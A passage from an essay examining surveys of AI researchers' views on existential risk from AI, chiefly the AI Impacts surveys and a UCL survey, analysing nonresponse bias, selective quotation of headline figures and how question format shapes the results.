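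The effect could be much larger than that of reweighting. Suppose k is 2 among highly cited authors and 1 among everyone else, counting anyone who gives at least 5% as worried. The formula for recovering the true share from the published one gives

0.59 / (0.59 + 2 × 0.41) ≈ 42%

If worried senior researchers were twice as likely to answer as unworried ones, only 42% of highly cited authors would be worried, instead of the 59% in the survey. If highly cited authors make up 20% of the people invited, the overall share would fall from 57.8% to 54.5%. If worried senior researchers were instead half as likely to answer, perhaps because they were busy working on the problem, about 74% of highly cited authors would be worried and the overall share would rise to 60.9%.

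Public records rarely include an opinion about extinction, so they can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. A better test would be to choose highly cited nonrespondents at random and have someone they know send them a single question about catastrophe. This might get answers from people like Mitchell, though it would need a higher response rate than Müller and Bostrom's personal emails, which few people answered.

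## The 2022 AI Impacts survey: how "half of AI researchers" was quoted

In June 2022, AI Impacts began rerunning its 2016 survey with almost identical questions. The team listed everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and divided them at random between its own survey and another group's. It then emailed about 4,271 people whose addresses it could find. By early August it had 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

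Respondents were again asked to assume that HLMI will exist, this time dividing 100% probability among five long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean was 14%, up from 9%. AI Impacts reported that 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance.

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that she had added two questions that name extinction explicitly because the phrase "extremely bad" had seemed ambiguous in retrospect. On the general question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. On the question about control, respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control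 future advanced AI systems" has the same result, and the median answer was 10%.

These medians look inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so nobody should think it more likely than extinction from AI in general. But different people answered each version, and Grace pointed out that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If 101 people each answer either 5% or 10%, the median is 5% when 50 of them answer 10%, and 10% when 51 do.

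### From "respondents" to "AI researchers"

The survey reached a large audience. By May 2023, AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of it, five in the New York Times. People quoted the 48% figure especially often, usually as "half".

In a 2023 essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that, according to a recent survey, "half of AI researchers" gave AI the same chance. Later in the essay he wrote "half of all AI researchers" without mentioning a survey, though he linked to the AI Impacts page both times. The news site Futurism repeated his first version.

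AI Impacts wrote "48% of respondents". "Half of AI researchers" seems to describe everyone in the field, including the 83% of invited authors who did not reply. Even if everyone had replied, the survey would have covered only authors from two machine learning conferences.

Tegmark's version also changed the outcome respondents were asked about. The question about an extremely bad outcome gives extinction as an example, so a respondent could have had something else in mind. The two newer questions are narrower, but they still combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. In its FAQ, AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction, and that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

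Quotations of the figure also left out the assumption that HLMI will exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone does. This researcher counts towards the 48%, but believes the chance of HLMI causing such an outcome is 2%.

The question closest to Tegmark's wording is the general version about extinction or disempowerment, which does not assume HLMI. Its 149 answers had a median of 5%, so at most 74 people, just under half, could have answered 10% or more. His number could therefore be nearly right for those respondents, but the page he linked to gives only the median.

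Other writers used the control version, which had the higher median. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin 2023) quotes the website of Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, which said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance "that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, collected further examples in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. In one, Harris posted a picture of a crashed airplane and reworded the outcome as "EVERYONE DIES".

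Harris and his co-presenter Aza Raskin also attributed the result to "over 700 top academics and researchers". That number matches the 738 people who answered any part of the survey, but only 162 answered the control version. AI Impacts had invited people because they had published at the conferences, and some were students.

### The corrections

A user of an online forum also wrote "48% of researchers" when trying to explain why the field seemed so calm if half of its members saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. The missing words mattered to that argument. If the 48% describes only the people who replied, the field may seem calm simply because most researchers are less worried.

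One reader objected that the figure was half of those who agreed to take the survey, and expected worried researchers to be more likely to agree. Another recalled that the organisers had tried to avoid this by not advertising a survey about AI doom, but was still very concerned about response bias and wanted the wording corrected. The post's author had thought the issue obvious, but agreed that the wording should remind readers of it and edited the post to say that the figure came from a survey. The revised sentence correctly describes the population as researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, but a reader could still take the 48% as a share of all those researchers rather than of those who responded.

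Another reader drew a comparison with philosophy. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but that doesn't show that most philosophers are. The reader was mainly criticising a different survey in the same post, of people working on long-term AI topics at organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind, but suspected a weaker effect of the same kind in the AI Impacts survey. The comparison fits the other survey better. Polling only philosophers of religion would misrepresent philosophers even if every one of them replied, because the organisers would have invited an unrepresentative group. AI Impacts invited authors from two general conferences, so any similar distortion would have to come mainly from who chose to answer.

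Tegmark's essay led to a similar exchange. One reader called his claim misleading because only 17% of the people contacted had responded. Another replied that the organisers had taken reasonable steps against bias and that the respondents did not seem to lean in any obvious direction. The second reader agreed that people citing the survey should mention the response rate, but doubted that a higher rate would change the results and suggested a bet on it. After learning of the organisers' precautions, the first reader was more inclined to see the sample as representative.

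Neither side of these exchanges had measured the opinions of nonrespondents, so the suspected bias and the apparent lack of one were both conjecture.

### The claim that only a handful answered

Some sceptics made a different mistake. Sundin noted that 738 people responded to the survey but "only 162 of these answered the question" about control. He divided 162 by the 4,271 people contacted and called the result "a response rate of 4 percent". Weiss-Blatt likewise wrote that "only 149" people, or 20% of respondents, had answered the general version, though she acknowledged that AI Impacts had put these questions to only some respondents. She also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people who gave at least 10% on the control version, and considered it a considerable exaggeration to present them as half of all AI researchers.

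The counts are correct, but they do not mean that most respondents refused to answer. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of the questions. A subset received one of the two extinction questions. Those who received the general version were not asked the control version, so their missing answers to it are not item nonresponse.

Sundin's 4% therefore uses the wrong denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that the survey software showed the control version to a quarter of participants. If all 4,271 people had taken part, only about 1,068 would have seen it. The response rate for the 162 answers would then be 15%, close to the 17% for the survey as a whole.

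Sundin also observed that the two questions deal only with dangers, and asked what this implied about the people who answered them. If people had chosen their own questions, those who picked extinction might well have been unusually worried, but the questions were assigned at random, which removes this problem. In its FAQ, AI Impacts describes the smaller group that answers each question as "an unbiased sample of the larger population". This is true if the population is the people who took the survey, but random assignment cannot correct for the authors who never took it.

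When half of 162 people give at least 10%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 percentage points either way. Sundin counted 559 answers to the extremely-bad-outcome question, so the margin for the 48% figure is about 4 points. The claim that about half of respondents gave at least 10% therefore does not depend on the 162 people, although the two groups answered different questions.

Sundin had a stronger argument about selective quotation. On the extremely-bad-outcome question, 9% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50%, while 20% gave the best outcome at least 50%. He suggested that anyone who took the survey seriously could just as well announce a "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise". That headline would be as misleading as the ones he criticised, but it shows how much a reader's impression depends on which answer is quoted.

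Some respondents may still have seen the extremely-bad-outcome question and skipped it. The question received 559 answers, and AI Impacts does not report in its summary how many of the other 179 respondents saw it. The share giving at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36% if all 179 would have answered below 10%, and rise to 61% if all of them would have answered 10% or more. Both extremes are unlikely, and very few people dropped out of the 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts did publish completion figures.

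### A misquoted result and a biased one

Whether a survey is biased is a separate question from whether people quote it accurately. An author counts as "worried" here if they would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If worried and unworried authors were equally likely to respond, the relative response rate k is 1, and about 48% of all the authors contacted were worried. Tegmark's "half" would then be roughly right for everyone contacted, but he would still have misreported the question.

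If worried authors were twice as likely to answer, the true share was

0.48 / (0.48 + 2 × 0.52) ≈ 32%

If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome were half as likely as others to answer, their share of everyone surveyed was about 65%. Whatever the response rates, it is accurate to say that 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. Restoring the words "of respondents" corrects the quotation but doesn't show the direction or size of any bias. Techdirt called on TIME and the New York Times to issue corrections. Tegmark's wording in TIME justified one, but his mistake is not evidence that the survey overstated concern.

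Weiss-Blatt also argued that the survey was open to bias because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, sponsored AI Impacts, and because the people who ran the survey already took the danger seriously. If invited researchers recognised these connections, those worried about AI might have been more willing to reply.

Grace has some informal evidence on this from the 2022 invitations, which she sent under various logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and sometimes under none. AI Impacts reports that every combination of logos she tried had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. The rates varied more between affiliations, but the differences seemed to be noise. Grace cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

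The logo could also change who replies without changing the response rate much. Suppose 30% of authors are worried, and 8% of each group, worried and unworried, answer an invitation without a logo. With the MIRI logo, 12% of the worried authors and 6.3% of the others answer. The overall response rate is still 8%, but the worried share of respondents rises from 30% to 45%. Grace would have to compare answers to the risk questions under each logo to detect such a shift.

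## The 2023 AI Impacts survey: did worried researchers reply more?

In 2023 AI Impacts repeated its survey and invited many more people. Grace and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the top machine learning conferences; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. By the time the survey closed on 24 October, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

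The team designed much of the procedure to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Recipients got an announcement, then an invitation and at least four reminders. The emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire it estimated would take about 16 minutes. In a pilot, it offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then decided to pay everyone.

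### The risk results

All participants received the extremely-bad-outcome question. The survey software also gave each of them one of three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, chosen at random. The general and control versions were the same as in 2022, and a new version covered only the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
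|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

On the extremely-bad-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%.

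This question had the lowest mean, which is odd because respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and that should if anything raise the probability of disaster. The format may be the reason, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, whereas the other questions asked for a single number. The share giving at least 10% differed by 13 points between questions, although the same pool of people answered all of them.

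### The case for overstatement

When AI Impacts posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called lilly objected that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Grace asked where this impression came from and why it was less biased than the survey. lilly cited conversations with two friends who were computer science professors, one of whom had said that the previous survey's results did not match colleagues' level of concern. Two professors' acquaintances are a far smaller and less random sample than the survey's, and lilly admitted that this was not enough to change anyone else's mind.

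The objection can be made without those conversations. With a 15% response rate, lilly argued, nobody can rule out a serious bias, and leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% for this reason. Grace and colleagues defend 15% as normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The response rate was therefore not unusually low for a large survey, but other large surveys could be biased too.

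A low response rate leaves more room for error. If 57.8% of respondents give at least 5% and nothing is known about the other 85% of the people invited, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. With a 60% response rate, the range would be 35% to 75%. Any narrower estimate from the 2023 survey needs an assumption about the people who did not reply.

Scientific American also reported criticism that the organisers' affiliations and funding bias the result. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, funded the survey. Funding could influence how the team words questions or reports answers, which would distort the results even if everyone replied. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace responds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders. She adds that it would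 be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to introduce bias. The team also preregistered its analysis plan and published the anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the reporting. The organisers' affiliations are more relevant to nonresponse, because recipients could see some of them before deciding whether to take part.

Even if nobody replied because of their opinion about risk, the sample could still contain too many worried people if those interested in AI safety were more likely to reply and also more worried. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts linked familiarity with AI safety to concern, but its response rate was only 10%, so the same bias may have affected its own sample. The 2023 survey found a similar link, however. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the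 subject, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

This kind of link usually produces less bias than the difference in response rates might suggest. For example, in a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 are interested in the long-term future of AI. Half of those 300 are worried, as are 30% of the other 700, so 360 researchers (36%) are worried. Interested researchers are twice as likely to reply, at 24% compared with 12%, so the survey gets 72 replies from them and 84 from the others. About 61 of these 156 replies (39%) come from worried researchers, which overstates concern by only 3 points. Worried researchers are about 1.15 times as likely to reply as those who aren't worried (k is about 1.15). This ratio would reach 2 only if every interested researcher were worried and nobody else were.

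### People who started the survey

Grace responded to the critics in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025, first addressing whether people had left when they saw what the survey was about. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

She then works out a worst case, in which the 5% who did not finish were the least concerned people in the sample and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, where the answer is still 5%. So dropouts and skipped questions cannot explain the median.

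Grace also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have quit on reaching those questions, and very few did. This is weaker evidence, because someone who has started a survey that pays $50 has a reason to finish it even if the questions seem silly, while a researcher who hasn't opened the email can avoid the survey by doing nothing.

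The 2022 survey provides a rough check on whether people who drop out are less worried. Only 73% of its respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues. The extinction questions came at the end of the 2023 survey. If they also came at the end in 2022, and less worried people were the ones who left, the 2022 answers should have been noticeably higher than the 2023 answers. But the mean for the general version was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean for the control version was 20.5% in 2022 and 19.4% in 2023. The populations and dates differed, and only about 150 people answered each version in 2022. Still, the comparison gives no sign that dropping out was closely related to concern.

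Another 492 people, 15% of the 3,270 who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. Grace says they could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned human extinction, which means many probably left before reaching it. She concludes that any bias from this group is small.

In the most extreme case, all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to 48.9%, and the median would drop just below 5%. But if about 40 of the 492 would have given 5% or more, the median would not change. More than half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so it is hard to believe that fewer than one in ten of the 492 would have. Grace's conclusion is therefore reasonable.

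These arguments cover only the small share of nonrespondents who opened the survey. The other 97%, 15,189 people with working addresses, never opened it. They are the people lilly was worried about, and the completion figures don't cover them.

### What the invitation gave away

Grace's main argument about people who never opened the survey is that the invitation was vague. Recipients who did not know the survey would ask about extinction could not easily have chosen to reply because of their views on it. On the forum, lilly agreed that concealing the topic was the right decision.

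The emails did contain some clues, since they named some of the organisers, gave affiliations that included AI Impacts and the University of Oxford, and linked to earlier surveys. Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that extinction is not very prominent on the linked pages. One of them, the abstract of the 2016 paper, is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. But by October 2023, recipients might also have known the survey from press coverage of the 2022 results, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to recognise it.

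Recognition could have biased the results in either direction. Someone who disliked the headlines might have deleted the email, or taken the survey to correct them. One person who replied to lilly also said that neither the mechanism nor its direction was clear.

Grace offers several reasons to think that recognition made little difference. The different logos she tried in 2022 had no clear effect on the response rate, though she did not test whether they changed who replied. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the response rate was higher and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same. The expansion from two venues to six in 2023 brought in many people who were unlikely to have taken an earlier survey, and answers about extinction hardly changed. (The paper's detailed comparison of the old and new venues covers predicted dates, not risk.)

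Her best evidence on this point comes from comparing regions. She expects researchers who studied in the United States to recognise the organisers more often than those who studied in Asia. If recognition were producing the high answers, American-educated researchers should have given higher ones. Instead, the median on the extinction questions was 5% for people who had studied in North America and 10% for people who had studied in Asia, though other differences between the regions could hide an effect of recognition.

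### Enthusiasts

A few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited, but Grace argues that safety specialists are too few to affect the results much. When the team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine".

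Even if every one of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 53%, which is still a majority. If they all gave it at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share at that threshold from 38% to 31%. Dedicated enthusiasts therefore cannot account for most of the concern in the survey.

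But the 10.3% figure leaves out many people who were merely interested. The next answer down was "a lot", which the survey illustrated with "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Grace and colleagues count 1,113 respondents who chose one of these two answers, or about 40% of the sample. Nobody knows how common such people are among nonrespondents. Interested people were about twice as likely to reply as the rest if only 25% of the field has thought this much about the subject, but equally likely if the true figure is 40%.

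Grace next considers the results without this larger group. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Such people are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of strong feelings about the subject, and they are less likely to know the organisers. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not create the 5% median.

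However, two groups can differ a good deal and still have the same median, because so many people give the same round numbers. On the extremely-bad-outcome question, about 20% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. With that many answers in this range, a group's median could stay there whether 50% or almost 70% of the group answered at least 5%. The equal medians therefore do not show that the two groups were equally worried, and on the extinction questions the more thoughtful group had a higher median.

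One table in the paper suggests a much larger difference. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% cannot be right, because the paper also reports a median of 5% for this group on the same question, so at most half of them gave more than 5%. The table is therefore not reliable evidence that enthusiasts inflated the results.

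### Sceptics who ignored the email

Removing enthusiasts from the analysis cannot correct for sceptics who never replied, because those sceptics would be missing from every group, including the group that had thought little about the subject.

Another invented field has 1,000 researchers, none of them enthusiasts, who have hardly thought about advanced AI. Of these, 300 think talk of superhuman machines is silly, would put the risk near zero, and ignore every survey about the future of AI. The other 700 have no settled view, but 60% of them would put the risk at 5% or more if asked. If 15% of the 700 reply, the survey receives 105 answers, 63 of them at or above 5%, and reports a median of at least 5%. Only 420 of the 1,000 researchers would give 5% or more, so the true median is below 5%. Grace's check would not detect this bias, because the respondents really had given the subject little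 thought.

If everyone else invited to the 2023 survey held the same views as the respondents, sceptics who never reply would have to make up about 13.5% of the people invited to bring the share giving at least 5% down to half. That is about 2,500 people, or 16% of the nonrespondents. Grace thinks that fewer people than this probably refused because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll of people who declined the 2024 survey, which suggested that something like 10% of nonrespondents did. If that 10% were all sceptics, the share would fall to 53%, which is still a majority, but a somewhat higher number of sceptics would eliminate it.

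The payment pilot might have provided a better test than any of these arguments, because it could have compared people's opinions directly instead of inferring them from citations or employers. The paid and unpaid groups each contained about 1,000 randomly chosen people. If worried researchers reply without payment while others need it, then among the people who answered before the team extended the payment to everyone, the unpaid group should have been more worried than the paid group. Grace and colleagues report the effect of payment on the response rate but not on the answers. With perhaps 100 answers in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

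In the discussion under AI Impacts' post, lilly proposed something similar on a larger scale. The organisers could invite 4,000 researchers at random and pay $100 to each one who replied. At a 30% response rate this would cost $120,000, compared with lilly's estimate of roughly $138,000 for the 2023 payments. Grace answered that she had tried offering $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. lilly found that hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. In her later FAQ, Grace lists paying some respondents much more as a way to estimate the remaining bias. Higher payments would probably not persuade everyone, since a researcher who objects to the questions on principle may refuse $100 as readily as $50.

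### Region and gender

Finally, Grace argues that one measurable bias makes the results too low. Researchers who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. (The paper describes this group as people in Asia, while the FAQ describes it as people who did their undergraduate study there.) A representative sample would include more of them, so the survey results would show more concern.

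A lower response rate among researchers who studied in Asia would make the survey understate concern, but only slightly. In the paper's regional breakdown of HLMI forecasts, 624 of 1,609 respondents (39%) had studied in Asia. If such researchers replied at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of the people invited. Suppose that 55% of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% of everyone else. These shares are assumptions, but they are consistent with the published medians and the overall results. Reweighting to match the people invited would then raise the overall share by about 1 percentage point (0.074 × 14).

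Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so correcting for gender would lower the result. Only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so even if they were 20 points less likely than men to give at least 10%, the correction would be about 0.7 points. This nearly cancels out the correction for region. Both corrections, like those for seniority and employer, are valid only if people who replied had the same views as others in their group who did not.

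### How much selection the results can withstand

Another forum user asked lilly to estimate the size of the suspected bias. The user started from a rough figure of 40% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. The user reasoned that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share might be about 20%. If they were 1.5 times as likely to reply, it might be 30%, and if the others were 1.5 times as likely, it might be 50%.

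The formula for k gives nearly the same answers. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others (k = 3), a published 40% becomes 18%. It becomes 31% if they were 1.5 times as likely (k = 1.5), and 50% if they were two-thirds as likely (k = 1/1.5).

The user thought a factor of 3 implausibly large and would have been surprised even by 2, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. If opinions about risk could double the response rate so indirectly, many other traits should have large effects too, but the largest demographic differences were only about a factor of 1.5. That makes 1.5 a sensible starting point, though the true factor could be larger because, as with the volunteers in American surveys, an attitude can affect participation in ways that demographic comparisons miss.

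The following table applies the formula to three of the published results. The corrected figures are illustrative arithmetic, not findings by Grace and colleagues, and nobody has measured k.

| Published result | Respondents | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1.5 | k = 1/1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% for an extremely bad outcome | 58% | 31% | 41% | 48% | 67% |
| At least 10% for an extremely bad outcome | 38% | 17% | 23% | 29% | 48% |
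| At least 10% on the control version | 51% | 26% | 35% | 41% | 61% |

A modest difference in response rates would be enough to undo the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others (k = 1.4), the share would fall to half. Response rates would then be about 17% among worried researchers and 13% among the others, and nobody could detect a gap that small without knowing what the nonrespondents think. The 5% median depends on the same majority, so it is just as sensitive to selection. The claim that half of researchers give at least a 10% chance is weaker still, because it holds only on the control version and fails there once k exceeds 1.06.

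The more cautious claim that most researchers do not completely rule out an extremely bad outcome would hold under somewhat more response bias. At least 64% of respondents gave such an outcome a probability above zero, so k would have to be about 1.8 or higher for the share among all researchers to be as low as half.

The finding that a substantial minority of researchers give at least 10% is much harder to explain away. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others (k = 2), the share would still be 23% on the extremely-bad-outcome question. For the share to be 10%, k would have to be about 5.5, with 55% of worried researchers replying and only 10% of the others. Nothing in the invitation makes such a large difference likely. Worried researchers may also have been less likely to reply. If they were about 60% as likely to reply as the rest, a majority of the field would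 give at least 10%.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says one reason to run the survey is to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. That assumption is false whatever the value of k. About 1,020 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if every nonrespondent had answered zero, those respondents would be 5.5% of everyone successfully invited.

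## The University College London survey: the 3% result

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey in summer 2024 in which about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Sceptics can quote that figure much as others quote the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys.

### Who took part

O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles on the preprint site arXiv. They invited a random sample of 99,516 and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) completed it. The team analysed 4,260 questionnaires (4.3% of those invited).

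The people invited were drawn at random, so they should resemble the whole list of authors, but those who replied may still differ from those who did not.

The team left out 1,058 completed questionnaires, about 20%. The paper lists only completion and consent as criteria, which does not explain why so many completed questionnaires were excluded. Leaving them out probably matters little for the 3% figure. If those people answered the question about worries as often as the others did, about 920 of them answered it. For the overall share naming existential risk to reach 10%, about 37% of those 920 would have had to name it, roughly eleven times the rate among everyone else.

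O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, since people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field, and they warn against reading too much into the results. They also point out that most respondents worked in universities, while companies increasingly dominate AI research.

The 3% result comes from answers given in summer 2024, although the paper appeared in March 2026. *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025), published when the first results came out, noted that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody has repeated the question to find out whether later progress changed researchers' views.

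### The open question

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, described the process in a summary for Responsible AI UK, a research programme that helped fund the survey. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she says the team tried automated methods first but found that reading the answers captured more of their range. She acknowledges that this left room for subjective judgment.

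These are the four most common codes, followed by five that concern advanced or uncontrolled AI:

| Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranks 16th of 50 codes. The most common worry appears in only about one answer in nine. Environmental harm, which gets a lot of attention elsewhere, appears in 1.3% of answers.

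The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the outcome in AI Impacts' extinction-or-disempowerment question. The UCL table uses that answer as an example of disempowerment, which it codes separately from existential risk. An answer about AI safety, which warned that AGI is approaching and nobody is ready, is an example of a third code.

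The last five rows of the table add up to 12.0%. Some answers may have received more than one of these codes, so the share with at least one is between 4.0% and 12.0%. The upper figure would overstate fear of catastrophe because the codes include milder answers. One answer coded "advanced AI" called AGI the most interesting worry, and the example for alignment is about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions.

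O'Donovan and colleagues did combine their codes for harmful use, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. If they had grouped the codes about advanced AI in the same way, their headline figure for long-term worries could have been up to three or four times as high, though still no more than half the figure for harmful use.

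### How people quoted the result

The full title of Karanam's summary is *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. She calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk", but also writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. That qualification is accurate, but a reader who sees only the title will miss it.

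*Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a later article on the website Intelligibberish, goes further by implying in its headline that the other 97% have no concern at all. The line beneath the headline correctly says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their top concern. The article then describes the 3% as a share of "the people actually building the systems", although few of the respondents worked for companies.

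The paper's abstract says that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". "Prioritise" is accurate, but the sentence doesn't specify that the figure is a share of respondents. Tegmark's claim about "half of AI researchers" had the same omission.

The abstract also advises policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A list of respondents' first worries cannot support that advice by itself. Policymakers can work on several risks at once, and choosing among them requires some idea of how likely and how bad each one is, which the open question did not cover.

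### Whether a low ranking means little concern

Karanam's title treats the share of people who name a risk first as the share who are concerned about it. This doesn't follow, because two hypothetical fields of 100 researchers could name the same worries but give different probabilities of an extinction-scale catastrophe.

| Researchers | First worry | Chance of catastrophe, field A | Chance of catastrophe, field B |
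|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Extinction | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | Misinformation | 10% | 0.1% |
| 27 | Malicious use | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | Hype | 0% | 0% |

In both hypothetical fields, the 50 researchers who name misinformation see fake videos every week and expect more of them. They put the chance that AI eventually causes a catastrophe at 10% in field A and 0.1% in field B. The UCL question would produce a 3% result in both fields, while a question asking for a probability would produce a median of 10% in field A and 0.1% in field B. Readers therefore can't tell from the 3% which field is the real one.

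The UCL survey also asked respondents to choose their concerns from a list, and Tech Brew reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news. Only 8.8% of answers to the open question mentioned misinformation. Similarly, 65% were concerned about the use of personal data without consent, but only 4.0% of open answers mentioned privacy. Few open answers mentioned these concerns even though most respondents held them, so the 3% result does not show that researchers were unconcerned about existential risk.

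Misinformation was about nine times as common in answers to the list question as in answers to the open one, and data privacy about sixteen times as common. These ratios cannot show how many respondents would have chosen existential risk from a list. Many people may tick a familiar worry without caring much about it, and existential risk could gain far more or far less than misinformation or data privacy did.

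Another survey shows that researchers can put human misuse first and still take a larger danger seriously. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. Most saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found this somewhat plausible. The sample is small and may have its own selection problems.

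Question format affects the results here too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement takes much less conviction than naming catastrophe as one's greatest worry.

A University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain found a similar pattern among the general public. Participants worried more about present harms than about a future catastrophe but took both seriously, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025).

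There is a reasonable argument for Karanam's view. We might expect someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity to find most other problems small by comparison. Between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, depending on the question, gave an extinction-like outcome at least that probability. If similar views were common among the UCL respondents, it is surprising that so few named this risk.

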